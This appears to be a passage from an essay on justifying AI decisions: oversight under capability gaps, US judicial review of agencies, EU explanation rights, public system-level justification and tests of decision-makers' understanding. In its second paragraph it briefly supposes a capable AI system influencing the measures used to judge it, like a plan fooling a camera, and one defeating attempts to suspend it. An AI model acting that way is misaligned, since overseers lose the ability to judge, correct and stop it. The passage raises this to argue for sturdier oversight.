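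This conclusion follows only if a justification has to retrace the reasoning. A system could find a choice by methods people cannot follow and still justify it with reasons they understand. AlphaZero found its bishop manoeuvre by a search that no person could carry out, but a strong player can check why the manoeuvre works. Rost argues that a system restricted to reasoning people can follow would lose its advantage. Rost is right about choices that have no short justification, such as a chess move that wins only after 300 more moves, or a treatment that depends on weighing sixty measurements.

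Raz's test does not require comparable minds either. People who know nothing about meteorology can judge a forecaster by whether it rains. Rost sees two difficulties in judging a very capable system this way. Its decisions may change the world so much that nobody can estimate what would have happened without them. It may also foresee and influence the measures people use to judge it, as the plan in the vault example fooled the camera. Because of this second difficulty, people need a measure the system cannot influence. Even overseers as clever as the system would need one.

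The assumption matters more for the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory, which holds that people are unfree if anyone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that power is never used. A patient who can refuse treatment is free in this sense, no matter how capable the sepsis system is. But if a superintelligent system could defeat any attempt to suspend it, the legal power to suspend it would not protect anyone.

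Rost also shows how several checks on power can fail together. A central bank that explains its decisions badly still has to answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders. These checks work because legislators, with help from economists, can judge the bank's performance. If overseers could not judge an AI system's performance, they could not evaluate its explanations, question it effectively or know when to replace it.

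However, the verdict on superintelligence is less informative than it seems. Rost calls the gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for such checks to work, so the checks fail beyond that point almost by definition. Rost answers the charge of circularity by showing that the same criteria give mixed results for existing institutions, but the gap in ability is smaller in all of them. Only tests of overseers, like the hospital exercise with planted mistakes, could show whether the gap is radical for a real system.

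### How American courts review experts

Courts have long had to review the decisions of people who know more than judges do. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, recounts that during the US Supreme Court's deliberations over a technical air-pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Judges usually examine an agency's stated reasons and the recorded evidence for them rather than redo its analysis, and they often ask only whether the decision was plausible.

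The reasons have to be the ones the agency relied on when it decided. In the 1940s the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they had bought during the company's reorganisation. It relied on rules about managers' duties that it believed courts had established. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that those rules did not support the order and sent the case back, without considering whether another reason might support it. The commission reached the same result again, this time relying on its own experience with reorganisations, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

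Judges generally do not ask what went on in an official's mind. In 1941 the Supreme Court held that the Secretary of Agriculture should never have had to testify about how he decided livestock dealers' fees. In 1971 it allowed such questions if officials had left no formal findings or if there was strong evidence of bad faith. That exception mattered in 2019, when the Secretary of Commerce said he had added a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question before he looked for a reason, and the Court rejected the reason he gave as contrived.

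Agencies must also consider alternatives. In 1983 the Court overturned a regulator's decision to drop a rule that required cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. The regulator had reasoned that most carmakers would fit belts people could easily detach, but it had not considered simply requiring airbags. The duty to consider alternatives resembles the comparative standard but is weaker, because an agency must explain why it rejected the obvious alternatives but does not have to prove that its choice is at least as good as all of them.

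An agency could therefore probably defend a decision with a justification unrelated to how an AI system had reached its recommendation, as long as an official had weighed and adopted that justification before deciding. The agency could not rely on a justification that a model wrote after someone sued. It would also have to defend the system's predictions if it had used them as evidence.

Caputo considers review of this kind second best, because courts hold officials accountable for "what experts say they did, not for what they actually did". Psychologists have found that people often cannot report accurately what influenced their judgements. When an examiner refuses a disability claim, nobody can verify that the written reasons were the real ones, and even the examiner may not know.

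AI might allow deeper inspection, because researchers can examine the values a network computes as it works. Caputo suggests that this might one day reveal whether a model had really considered an alternative proposed by a member of the public, or whether its stated reasons were a pretext. Caputo acknowledges that current methods give only limited insight. But engineers can already rerun a system with one fact changed, which isn't possible with a human examiner, who can't forget a claim and decide it afresh.

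If courts used such evidence, they would hold AI to a stricter standard than they hold officials. They would have good reason to, because an examiner with a hidden bias may decide a few hundred claims a year, while a model could repeat the same bias in every claim in the country. US federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI by April 2026 and classed 445 of them as high-impact.

Caputo's more immediate proposal is that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions, and that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems properly. This would add to procedures that are already slow. One revision of the US limit on fine particles in the air, which changed a single number, took three years and drew 700,000 public comments. Caputo accepts that the proposal fails if audits become more expensive as fast as the systems become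 more complex.

### What European law requires

European data protection law deals more directly with causes. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the resulting judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data it used and how. The judgment also requires the explanation to be concise and intelligible, as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

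A justification unrelated to how the system decided would therefore not be enough. Suppose Sam's bank refused him automatically and told him only that his credit score was below a reasonable threshold. If his address had also counted against him, the bank would have left out something he was entitled to know.

But the court did not require a complete causal account. It held that merely handing over the algorithm would not be a concise and intelligible enough explanation, and that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result. If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

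Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people who are significantly affected by a decision based on an AI system's output and consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, the right also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring. Treatment recommendations are not on that list, so the patient with sepsis would not have this right.

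Article 86 leaves more room for justifying reasons. If a bank officer refused Sam for reasons of her own, those reasons would be main elements of the decision, even if an AI system had suggested the refusal on other grounds. She would still have to tell him what part the system had played, but the wording does not clearly require her to explain how the system reached its output.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use the right yet. The Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026. The European Union amended it in July through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that this date did not change. An unofficial guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI: what changed in the EU AI Act*, lists eleven amendments, none of them to Article 86. But under the amended *Article 113*, the rules that classify the Annex III uses as high-risk apply only from 2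 December 2027. Lawyers could read Article 86 as already covering the systems listed in Annex III, or as covering none of them until the classification takes effect.

### Justifying the system to the public

Both European rights entitle individuals to explanations. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance* that such explanations can increase the state's power over the people who receive them. Suppose a child-protection algorithm told parents that they could keep their child if they moved house or had mental health treatment. They would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them. Publishing the technical details would mainly help experts, often from the companies that build such systems, and would leave officials and the public dependent on those experts.

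Pamuk proposes that officials instead give a system-level justification. They would explain in public why they use the system, what they designed it to optimise, how they weighed one kind of error against another, and who gains and loses. Citizens could then hold the responsible officials to account through hearings, protests and the press, and judge the system by political standards as well as legal ones.

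Pamuk's best example is a simple algorithm that the British government used to predict students' grades in 2020, after Covid-19 led it to cancel A-levels, the exams for school leavers. The predictions were based partly on each school's past results and each student's rank within the school. Almost 40 percent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the largest reductions. Telling one of them that a higher rank would have improved her grade would have hidden this pattern. The government's justification, that it wanted to limit grade inflation and preserve past averages, let the public connect the pattern to officials' choices. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator resigned. According to Pamuk, the algorithm broke no law, so a legal challenge might have failed.

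A system-level justification has to be true of how the system works, at least in outline. The government's aims explained the grades only because the designers had built those aims into the algorithm. But a system-level justification need not explain any particular decision, and that is a serious gap. Pamuk also discusses a US policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups and revoking the visas of students it identifies. If officials published their definition of support, the public could object to it. A student whose post the system had misread would also need to know which post it was.

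### Testing whether decision-makers understand

Officials can also publish a justification they do not understand. *Automation Without Understanding* argues that no institution can stand behind a verdict that no human understands. This is too strong as a general rule. In November 2026, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib announced full confidence in the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone could explain why the hypothesis was true. But they understood what the theorem stated and how the programs had checked it, and an official who approves an AI system needs comparable knowledge.

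Developers of the most advanced AI can write a safety case, a document that uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough to use. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but it may now be very weak evidence of that, because AI can write a coherent one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to test for that understanding.

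Under the proposal, a decision-maker has to show that she understands the decision, why she has framed it as she has, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. Tests would examine whether she can explain each of these, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. She also has to list what she does not understand and say whether it matters. A hospital director who wanted to approve the sepsis system might have to predict what would happen if the heart ward started taking other kinds of patients. She could do that without following the network's calculations if she knew that the ward influenced its recommendations.

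Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its products. This led them to revise the decision, the system and the safety argument. They also devised tests for the decision-maker but have not yet given them to anyone, so no one knows whether people who pass would make better decisions.
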